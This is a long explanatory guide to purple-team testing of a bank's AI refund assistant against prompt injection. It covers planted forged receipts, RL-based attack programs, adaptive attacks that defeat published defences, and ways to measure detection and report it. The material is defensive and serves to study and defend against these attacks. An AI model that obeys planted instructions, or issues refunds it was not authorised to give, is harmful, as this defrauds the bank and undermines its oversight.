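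The bank could look across accounts for one receipt image in several refund claims, or for many claims from the same phone. These links can be innocent, since couples share tablets and parents help their children with banking. If 2,000 customers a day ask for refunds and 1% of them share a device with another claimant, that link alone would raise 20 false alerts a day, as many as the strict filter does. Linking accounts this way also requires the bank to keep more customer data for longer.

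### Training the model itself

Developers can also train a model to resist attacks. He and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) and OpenAI's 2025 account of hardening its Atlas browser as examples of common industry practice. Many of the attack programs that supply the training examples, including OpenAI's, use reinforcement learning, which rewards them for each successful attack.

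He et al. tested whether a more successful attacker provides better training data, using two existing attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Against a small Qwen model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of 560 training tasks, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer. Against a Llama model, their success rates were much closer, at 27% and 25%.

The researchers then trained both models on each program's attacks, using two methods, copying correct actions and reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks were compromised by the most successful of these three attacks. Its third column is for PIPETTE-Red, the researchers' own attack program.

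| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama, reinforcement | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Training on PISmith's attacks gave worse protection in three of the four cases, but only the first difference is large, and the other three amount to one or two tasks each. The results are good evidence that a higher attack success rate doesn't guarantee better training data, but much weaker evidence that it makes the data worse.

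This probably happened because both programs found a few strategies that worked and kept rewording them. PIPETTE-Red discourages this. A language model first describes how each successful attack diverts the assistant from its task, and the software condenses these descriptions into a list of basic strategies. Another language model then rates, from 0 to 1, how fully the known strategies explain a new attack. The attack program gets an extra reward of 1 minus this rating, but only if the attack works. A reworded old attack therefore earns almost no extra reward.

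PIPETTE-Red was also the most successful attacker of the three, so strong attackers can supply good training data if they vary their methods. But it collected the most attacks, which may account for part of the improvement, as He et al. acknowledge. They haven't checked their strategy ratings against human judgement.

Training a model to resist attacks can make it less useful. With no attack present, the Llama model completed 39 of 97 ordinary tasks before training, but only 15 after it was trained to copy correct actions on RL-Hammer's attacks. The model probably learned to treat any document containing something like an instruction as suspect, and many harmless documents contain such text.

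To reduce this loss, He and colleagues trained the models to make two checks before acting: whether the latest document tries to redirect the task, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. They also rewarded each word that the model would be more likely to write if told to ignore the planted text than if told to obey it. After this training, Llama completed 40 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Qwen completed 63, up from 60 before training.

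The complete method also worked well against attack programs that made up to 250 attempts per task and adapted as they went. These programs succeeded on at most 10% of tasks across three models. Without the defence, the stronger program had succeeded on 92.5% of tasks against one of these models, GPT-OSS-20B. But the largest model completed the user's task less often under attack after training, in 87.5% to 90% of cases compared with 97.5% before.

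None of this directly shows how to train a separate detector such as the bank's input filter, because the researchers trained only the models that carry out the tasks. They did compare their method, PIPETTE, with existing detectors. Under one type of attack, a detector called PromptGuard let through 0.24% of attacks on Qwen, compared with 1.43% for PIPETTE. But users got their task done in only 16% of those cases with PromptGuard, compared with 58% with PIPETTE, because PromptGuard discards the whole suspicious document, including the parts the user needs.

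A detector trained on a thousand wordings of one attack strategy would probably have the same blind spots as a model trained that way. To confirm this, someone would have to train one detector on that kind of data and another on many different strategies, then compare them.

### Taking away a permission

If the assistant can't do something harmful, the bank has less to detect. A comparison by He and colleagues includes CaMeL, a design in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents. With CaMeL on Qwen, attacks succeeded in 1.7% of cases on average, compared with 33% without a defence. Users under attack got their task done 37% of the time, down from 44%, because the design also blocks legitimate work that depends on what a document contains.

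The bank could start with a much simpler restriction, letting the document search return only the bank's own documents and files the customer uploaded in the conversation. A customer rarely has a good reason to see another customer's receipt, though joint account holders may need an exception. This would block the route used in all 12 planted-document attempts, including the four that never appeared in the logs.

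The assistant could also use the customer's own access rights when it looks up a balance, so that it can't read anyone else's. Together, the two restrictions would stop 8 of the 12 logged attempts that no detector flagged. To do the same, a better filter would have to recognise those eight attacks every time, in any wording.

The other four undetected attempts involve refunds, where a restriction would inconvenience customers more. The bank could allow automatic refunds only for charges that appear on the customer's own account and send all other claims to staff, but honest customers with unusual claims would then wait longer.

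The engineers should log every request that a restriction blocks. Once the restriction is in place, an assistant that tries to open a stranger's account is either malfunctioning or under attack, so alerts on blocked requests should produce few false positives.

### Overfitting to the attacks at hand

A detector overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples and fails on cases that lack them. For example, the red team might submit all its forged receipts from accounts opened in October, with claims just under €100. A filter trained on them could detect every saved attack by flagging claims of about that size from new customers. It would then miss a fraudster with an old account and flag many honest new customers.

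The same problem can affect an entire field if researchers all use similar tests. Meta SecAlign is a model trained to resist prompt injection. In earlier public tests, which rely on a few fixed templates, fewer than 5% of attacks on it succeed. When Abdelnabi and colleagues tried attacks from their contest on it, 32% succeeded.

Generated variants are the first remedy. Peng and colleagues found that variants helped enormously, while He and colleagues found that rewording the same strategies added little protection. The results probably differ because Peng's team tested altered versions of attack families that the detector had already seen, while He's team tested unfamiliar attacks. Variants should help the bank catch a fraudster who edits last month's attack, but the bank needs other attack families to prepare for one who invents something new.

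Asking more people to write attacks doesn't guarantee variety. Purpura and colleagues report that crowdsourced attacks often follow a few templates. Separating the attacker's goal from the disguise is more systematic. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) have a language model list specific examples of each goal and ways of disguising a request, and then combine the two. With five goals, eight disguises and three languages, the bank would have 120 combinations. An engineer should still check which ones work, since some will make no sense.

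Padmakumar and colleagues also point out that the data used to train most content-safety filters contains few examples of attacks, such as data theft, on systems with tools. A filter that the bank bought to catch insults and dangerous advice may therefore be poor at detecting refund fraud, even if its published scores are high.

Abdelnabi and colleagues used a language model to sort successful attacks from their second phase into 12 families, including false authority, social pressure and forged summaries. They then generated 500 new attacks from this list. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2. Even a few working attacks from a family that the bank's own testers overlooked would be useful, so the bank doesn't need a high success rate.

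The training set also needs harmless messages that resemble attacks. Sharma and colleagues listed permitted topics as well as forbidden ones, so that their filters were trained on ordinary questions about household chemicals as well as attempts to make weapons. They made the list of permitted topics much longer, among other changes, to reduce refusals. The improved filters still affected chemistry questions more than other traffic. An average false-positive rate can hide a group of customers who get refused far more often than everyone else.

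For the bank, good look-alikes include blurry photos of genuine receipts, angry but truthful complaints, and shop receipts that say "refund the customer within 14 days". Reviewers can supply many of these from alerts they have closed as false alarms. Somebody should check a sample first, because the secret phase showed that reviewers sometimes close real attacks, and a mislabelled attack would train the filter to let similar attacks through. The engineers should keep some attack families out of the training set for the retest.

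The head of customer operations has to decide about automatic refunds by 18 December, a week after the joint phase ends. By then, the engineers can probably restrict the document search and balance lookups, correct the refund rule and add the receipt link to the alerts. A retrained filter needs more time to run silently on live traffic, so she should decide without counting on it.

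## Retesting, measuring the change and reporting it

Because at least one undeserved refund went unnoticed in the secret phase, staff have handled all refunds above €20 since 18 December, as the scope requires. The retest in January 2027 has to show whether the bank has fixed the problem and can let the assistant pay larger refunds again.

As before, the bank tests its filters and rules openly on the copy, and tests its reviewers with a few secret attempts on the live assistant. The secret attempts need new customer accounts because the reviewers saw the names on the old ones in the joint session.

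### Five measures, and how they mislead

The control team should write down its definitions before anyone sees the new results, because most of these measures have more than one reasonable definition.

| Measure | Definition at the bank | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate by layer | Share of attacks that each layer records, flags or recognises | If one layer blocks an attack, the next has nothing to detect |
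| False-positive rate | Share of harmless conversations that the detectors flag | A real attack that a reviewer closes by mistake looks like a false alarm |
| Time to detect | From the attacker's first message until a reviewer recognises the attack | Attacks that nobody recognises have no time, so they drop out of the average |
| Time to contain | From the first message until the route is closed | The clock may stop when a reviewer freezes an account, with the planted document still in the store |
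| Share of flags captured | Attempts that reach their goal, out of all attempts | It changes with the testers' skill and the version of the model |

Of the 40 secret attempts, 34 left a record (85%) and 22 raised a flag (55%). Reviewers recognised 12 (30%) and contained 8 (20%). A report could make these results look better by calling the 85% figure the detection rate. Company networks have similar gaps between logging and alerting. Security Risk Advisors (2026), a consulting firm that sells purple-team exercises, found that organisations logged bulk downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, 70% of the time but raised an alert only 24% of the time.

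The bank's repairs complicate the comparison. The document search now returns only the bank's documents and the customer's own uploads, so a document planted by someone else never reaches the assistant. If the bank counted that as a missed detection, its detection rate would fall because it had blocked a route of attack. For the retest, the engineers switch this restriction off on the copy so that every attack reaches the detectors, and then test the restriction separately.

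False positives are hard to compare between months. January brings genuine refund claims for returned Christmas presents, so a filter could raise more false alarms than in November without having got worse. Running the old and new filters over the same weeks of traffic avoids this problem. Someone also has to recheck a sample of closed alerts. As the threshold arithmetic showed, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce enough alerts to take up a reviewer's whole day.

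Detection times depend heavily on which event counts as detection. In attempt 23, an alert reached a reviewer four minutes after the tester's claim, but she closed it and nobody noticed the theft. If the alert counted as detection, this attempt would be wrongly recorded as a quick detection.

The average time to recognise an attack can also rise as reviewers improve. Suppose reviewers recognise four attacks after 10 minutes each and miss the rest. After training, they recognise the same four in the same time and four harder ones after an hour each. The average rises from 10 minutes to 35. It is safer to report the share of all attempts that reviewers contain within an hour, which matches the claim in the scope.

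The €20 limit alone would reduce undeserved refunds, and so captured flags, even if no detector had improved. The success rate also depends on whether it is counted per flag or per attempt. A red team that makes 40 attempts and captures each of its three flags once can report three out of three, while the bank reports three out of 40.

### Why 38 out of 40 proves little

The red team now runs the original 40 attacks against the tuned detectors, followed by 40 held-out attacks. These have the same mix of goals but come from families the engineers haven't seen.

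| Attacks | Flagged | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 40, before tuning | 22 | 55% | 40–69% |
| The same 40, after tuning | 38 | 95% | Not useful, because the engineers tuned on these attacks |
| 40 held-out attacks, after tuning | 26 | 65% | 50–78% |

The intervals show which true detection rates are reasonably compatible with each result. They use Wilson's method, which works well for small samples:

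interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of attacks flagged, n is the number of attacks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The rise from 55% to 95% confirms that most of the repairs are in place, but it doesn't show that the filter would catch new attacks, since a filter that had simply memorised the 40 texts would score 100%. Repeating the saved attacks after every change is an easy way to check that the repairs stay in place. The two misses are worth a closer look, because if the old detectors caught either attack, the tuning has broken something.

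The held-out result is a better guide to how the detectors handle new attacks, but it doesn't establish an improvement. The rise from 55% to 65% has a 95% interval from about 11 percentage points worse to 30 points better. The bank would need about 375 attacks before tuning and another 375 afterwards to have an 80% chance of confirming a real rise of that size.

The held-out attacks might also be easier or harder than the originals. The engineers can account for this by running the old filters and rules on the saved records of the held-out attacks. Suppose the old configuration flags 20 of the 40, and the new one flags the same 20 plus six others. If tuning made no real difference, changes would be equally likely in both directions, and all six would be in the same direction only about 3% of the time. That is fairly good evidence of an improvement, provided the six aren't rewordings of one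 attack.

### Sixty attempts without a miss

Suppose the engineers improve the filter further, and it flags all of the next 60 attacks. A filter that misses 5% of attacks would still flag 60 in a row about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046), so the bank can't rule out a miss rate of about 5%. At 20 attacks a day, that rate would let through an average of one a day.

Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. After n independent attempts without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To lower that limit to 1%, the bank would need 300 attempts without a miss.

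The attempts have to be independent, which means that the result of one gives no clue to the result of another. Sixty rewordings of the same forged receipt don't qualify, because a filter that recognises the underlying trick will probably catch all of them, and a filter that doesn't may miss them all. A standard correction estimates how many independent attempts such a set is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

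In this formula, m is the number of variants of each attack, and r measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Six attacks with ten wordings each make 60 attempts. If r is 0.5, these count as about 11 independent attempts, and a result with no misses would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 24%. If r is 1, they count as only six, and the limit rises to 39%. Both limits come from the exact calculation because the rule of three is too rough for such small numbers.

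The bank's first result has the same weakness, because the red team tried 20 attacks twice each. If both tries of an attack always gave the same result, the interval around 55% would widen from 40–69% to 34–74%.

The reviewers' results will be even less certain. If the red team makes eight secret attempts in January and reviewers contain every one within an hour, the true failure rate could still be 31%. With at most €100 at stake per refund, the head of customer operations might accept that and raise the limit in steps, perhaps to €50 first. The result would be much too weak to justify letting the assistant change postal addresses.

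Repeated attack attempts can be far from independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with up to ten and 63.0% with up to 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have risen from 4.7% to 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Presumably some targets were much easier to attack than others. Even so, testing with only one attempt can make a defence look much stronger than it would after 100.

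### Attackers who change their approach

A fraudster who fails will change something and try again, but the 40 held-out attacks stay the same whatever the filter does. Results from those attacks therefore overstate how safe the bank is against a persistent fraudster. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts. Most of the original evaluations had found almost no successful attacks.

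The gap in success rate between fixed and adaptive attacks varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several defences. On a small Qwen model, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the adaptive ones 41.8%. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

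Results also depend on how long the attacker keeps going. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could send it 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget tested. A resistance figure is therefore hard to interpret without the attacker's budget.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a detector that does 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. That seems plausible for detectors that all rely on the same clue, but the paper bases the claim on other people's results. It suggests combining detectors that rely on different kinds of evidence, which supports checking the refund as well as the text of the receipt.

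The bank can add an adaptive round to its retest, in which a tester gets 50 tries at each of ten goals on the copy and may change her approach after every try. She should see only what a fraudster would see, such as a refusal or a blocked account. The report gives the number of goals she reached, and the tries and hours they took. If she reaches three goals, each after more than 40 tries, the bank can ask whether its live system would have blocked her account long before that.

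### What defenders have answered

Two large AI companies have since published their own approaches, though not explicitly in reply to Nasr and colleagues. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop in which an automated attacker looks for new prompt injections against the company's browser agent. OpenAI trains the agent against those that work and uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards. The attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI hopes will keep the attacker ahead of outsiders. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies its human testers had missed, but gives no success rates from before and after the repairs. It also says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

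Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) instead limits what an agent can do. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. The bank's assistant has all three, so Meta would want a person or another reliable check to approve its actions. Staff now approve refunds above €20, and a rule in the payment system that confirms the double charge could cover the rest.

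Several researchers also want to move the decisive check out of the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.02%, but the rule assumes independent attempts, and these probably weren't, because one attacking system produced them all. Code can also recognise a secret more easily than a dishonest refund claim.

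Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly tested this newer kind of defence on fixed attacks, which had already made older defences look strong. They tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against fixed rules. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They used only one small model and one attack template, and they don't claim to have settled the question.

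The bank's restrictions on document search and balance lookups are defences of this kind. They should have their own adaptive test, in which the tester knows the exact rules.

### Does purple teaming improve detection over time?

Showing that purple teaming works is harder than showing that a filter got better. The strongest evidence would come from a controlled comparison in which some randomly chosen teams do the exercise, others don't, and all then face the same attacks. Nobody appears to have published one, either for AI systems or for company networks.

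*SAIBERSOC* (2020) shows that an experiment of this kind is possible. The researchers injected two simulated attacks into the data that 63 groups of students were monitoring, 31 with a better monitoring set-up and 32 with a worse one. The groups with the better set-up submitted 89 incident reports, 29 of which described the injected attacks. The other groups submitted 73 reports, and 19 described the attacks. But the experiment compared monitoring set-ups, and none of the groups did a purple-team exercise.

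A bank could run a small version itself by choosing half of its reviewers at random to attend the next joint session. A few weeks later, the control team would place the same test alerts in everyone's queues and compare the two groups' decisions. The untrained reviewers would pick up some of the lessons from their colleagues, so the test would probably understate the benefit, but the bank would still have better evidence than most companies do.

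Security Risk Advisors reports significantly better results at organisations that ran two to four purple-team exercises a year, based on more than 160 exercises covering over 8,300 tests of attack techniques. This association doesn't establish that more frequent exercises caused the better results, since companies that pay for several a year may also have more staff and better tools. The firm also profits if readers conclude that they should buy more exercises.

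eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* covers yearly measurements by Picus, a company that simulates attacks. For the ten ransomware families that defences blocked least often, the average share blocked fell from about 44% in 2025 to 32% in 2026. Picus recommends continuous testing because defences can degrade as configurations change. That is sensible advice, but the figures concern prevention, and choosing the worst ten tends to exaggerate a decline. Some of them would have scored badly in 2026 by chance after a better year.

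The rest is testimony, including CISA's report of faster responses at the federal agency and OpenAI's account of its browser. There are good experiments on individual repairs to AI systems, such as those by Peng and colleagues and by He and colleagues, but they didn't include human defenders.

The exercise is still worth doing, since it showed the bank six unlogged attacks that it would otherwise not have known about. Its business case should rest on gaps found and closed, because there is very little evidence to support a promise that the detection rate will rise by some percentage.

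### The reports and their deadlines

Articles 12 and 13 of the European Commission's regulation set the timetable for regulated tests. The last column shows the dates that would apply if the bank's test were regulated.

| Document or step | Deadline | Date for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Red team report | 4 weeks after the active attack phase ends | 25 December 2026 |
| Blue team report, replay and purple-team exercise | 10 weeks after the active attack phase ends | 5 February 2027 |
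| Summary report and remediation plan | 8 weeks after the authority confirms that both team reports are complete | 26 April 2027, if the authority confirms on 1 March |

The last deadline falls eight weeks after the authority's notification. The articles set no deadline for that notification, so when the attacks end, a firm can't yet calculate the final date. The bank's test is voluntary, and its first decision fell on 18 December, before even the red team's report would have been due. For that decision, the head of customer operations needed only two pages and the table of outcomes.

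The red team's report has to cover the flags reached and missed, the successful and unsuccessful attack paths, any help the testers received, and the causes of successful attacks. The ECB also wants the testers to judge whether the firm's detection was adequate and to describe what they could have done with more time. They should keep recommendations about root causes separate from those about individual findings. At the bank, for example, adding a receipt link to the alert fixes a finding, but the root cause may be that engineers design alerts without anyone asking reviewers what they need.

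In its report, the blue team lists what it detected at each attack step, with the matching log entries, and gives its analysis of the causes. The ECB asks it to include any rules or settings it changed during the test. Calculating a detection rate requires a record of these changes, because an attack in week four may have met different defences from one in week one. The blue team can also accept a finding but reject the proposed repair, for example because a fix is already under way.

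Article 13 specifies what the remediation plan must contain for each finding. One of the bank's entries might look like this:

| Required content | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Shortcoming | Reviewers wrongly closed seven refund attacks that the systems had flagged |
| Repair, priority and completion date | Link each refund alert to the uploaded receipt. High priority, complete before the January retest |
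| Root cause | The alert showed only an amount and an account number |
| Person responsible | Head of fraud operations |
| Risk of doing nothing | Forged receipts continue to get past reviewers |
| Risk of the repair | Reviewers see more customer documents and may need longer for each alert |

The last row matters because a repair can itself cause harm. The new refund rule, for example, would have flagged every honest fee refund.

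Both teams' reports can include a summary for senior managers. The retest summary could read: "The detectors flagged 26 of 40 new attacks. The true rate is probably between 50% and 78%, so we can't yet say they have improved." The 95% detection rate on familiar attacks belongs further down, with an explanation.

### Who keeps the attacks

A thief who obtained the reports or saved attacks could copy a working prompt and try it in seconds. Under the ECB's guidance, the tested firm keeps the reports, restricts access and records who has each copy. The reports use the test's code name instead of the firm's name. The authority's test managers may at least read them on site and can request a version without sensitive information. The testers' copies fall under the European Commission's clean-up duties, so a testing firm shouldn't add attacks from the test to its own library unless the contract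 allows it.

For an AI system, the attacks also need to be divided into a tuning set and a held-out set. The detection engineers get the tuning set, and the control team lead keeps the held-out set where the engineers can't open it. If the filter's supplier asks for "all the test data" to improve its product, the lead should refuse, because sharing the held-out set would spoil the next retest.

Once the engineers have studied the 14 attacks that their detectors missed in January and fixed the detectors to catch them, the held-out set becomes ordinary tuning data, and the red team has to write a new one. The scope requires the transcripts to be deleted after the retest, but the bank could keep only the attack texts for later checks if it first removes all customer details and amends that line of the scope.

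### When to tell the model provider

The European Commission's regulation has no rule on reporting a weakness to an AI model's provider, so the bank should include one in its contract with the provider. The bank can usually work out who needs to fix the weakness by running the attack on the same model with a different system prompt and none of the bank's documents or tools. If the attack still works, other companies that use the model are probably exposed, and the bank should tell the provider within days. If the attack works only because the refund tool can pay any customer, the bank has to fix the tool.

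If the testers see data from another of the provider's customers, the control team should stop that line of testing and call the provider the same day, even during the secret phase. If the provider has a contact on the control team, the call needn't reveal the test to anyone else.

The report should come from the bank, since the testers can't disclose results on their own authority. It should contain the model version, how many runs succeeded out of the total, and the shortest example that shows the problem, with no customer data. The bank and the model provider can then agree on when to tell others. If the provider fixes the weakness by changing the model, the bank has to retest.

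### When to test again

TrustedSec, a security company that offers purple-team exercises, recommends one every quarter, with extra exercises after major incidents, technology rollouts or policy changes, though its advice isn't specific to AI. A quarterly schedule is too frequent for a full exercise on one assistant and too infrequent to keep up with model changes, which can arrive on any day. It makes more sense to match each retest to the event that prompts it.

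| Event | Smallest useful retest |
|---|---|
| The provider changes the model | Saved attacks on the copy, several runs each, then a fresh held-out set |
| Someone rewrites the system prompt | Saved attacks, plus ordinary customer requests to check that the assistant still helps |
| The assistant gets a new tool or wider permissions | New attacks written for that tool, because the saved ones never used it |
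| The search covers a new document source, or someone turns on memory | Planted documents that enter by the new route |
| Engineers change a filter or threshold | Saved and held-out attacks, plus a silent run on live traffic |
| A real attack succeeds | That attack and variants of it, then a secret test of the response |
| New reviewers start, or their instructions change | A few secret test alerts |

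Engineers can automate the saved attacks and run them overnight after any change. New tools and permissions need more thought, because an assistant can pass every old test and still have a dangerous new ability. If the bank lets its assistant change postal addresses in March, engineers can learn almost nothing about the risks of that change from the January results on refunds.

Changes to the model are the hardest to plan for, because the provider decides when they happen. If the provider gives two weeks' notice, the bank can run the saved attacks before any customer uses the new version. Otherwise, someone at the bank has to notice the new version number in the log before the bank knows to retest.
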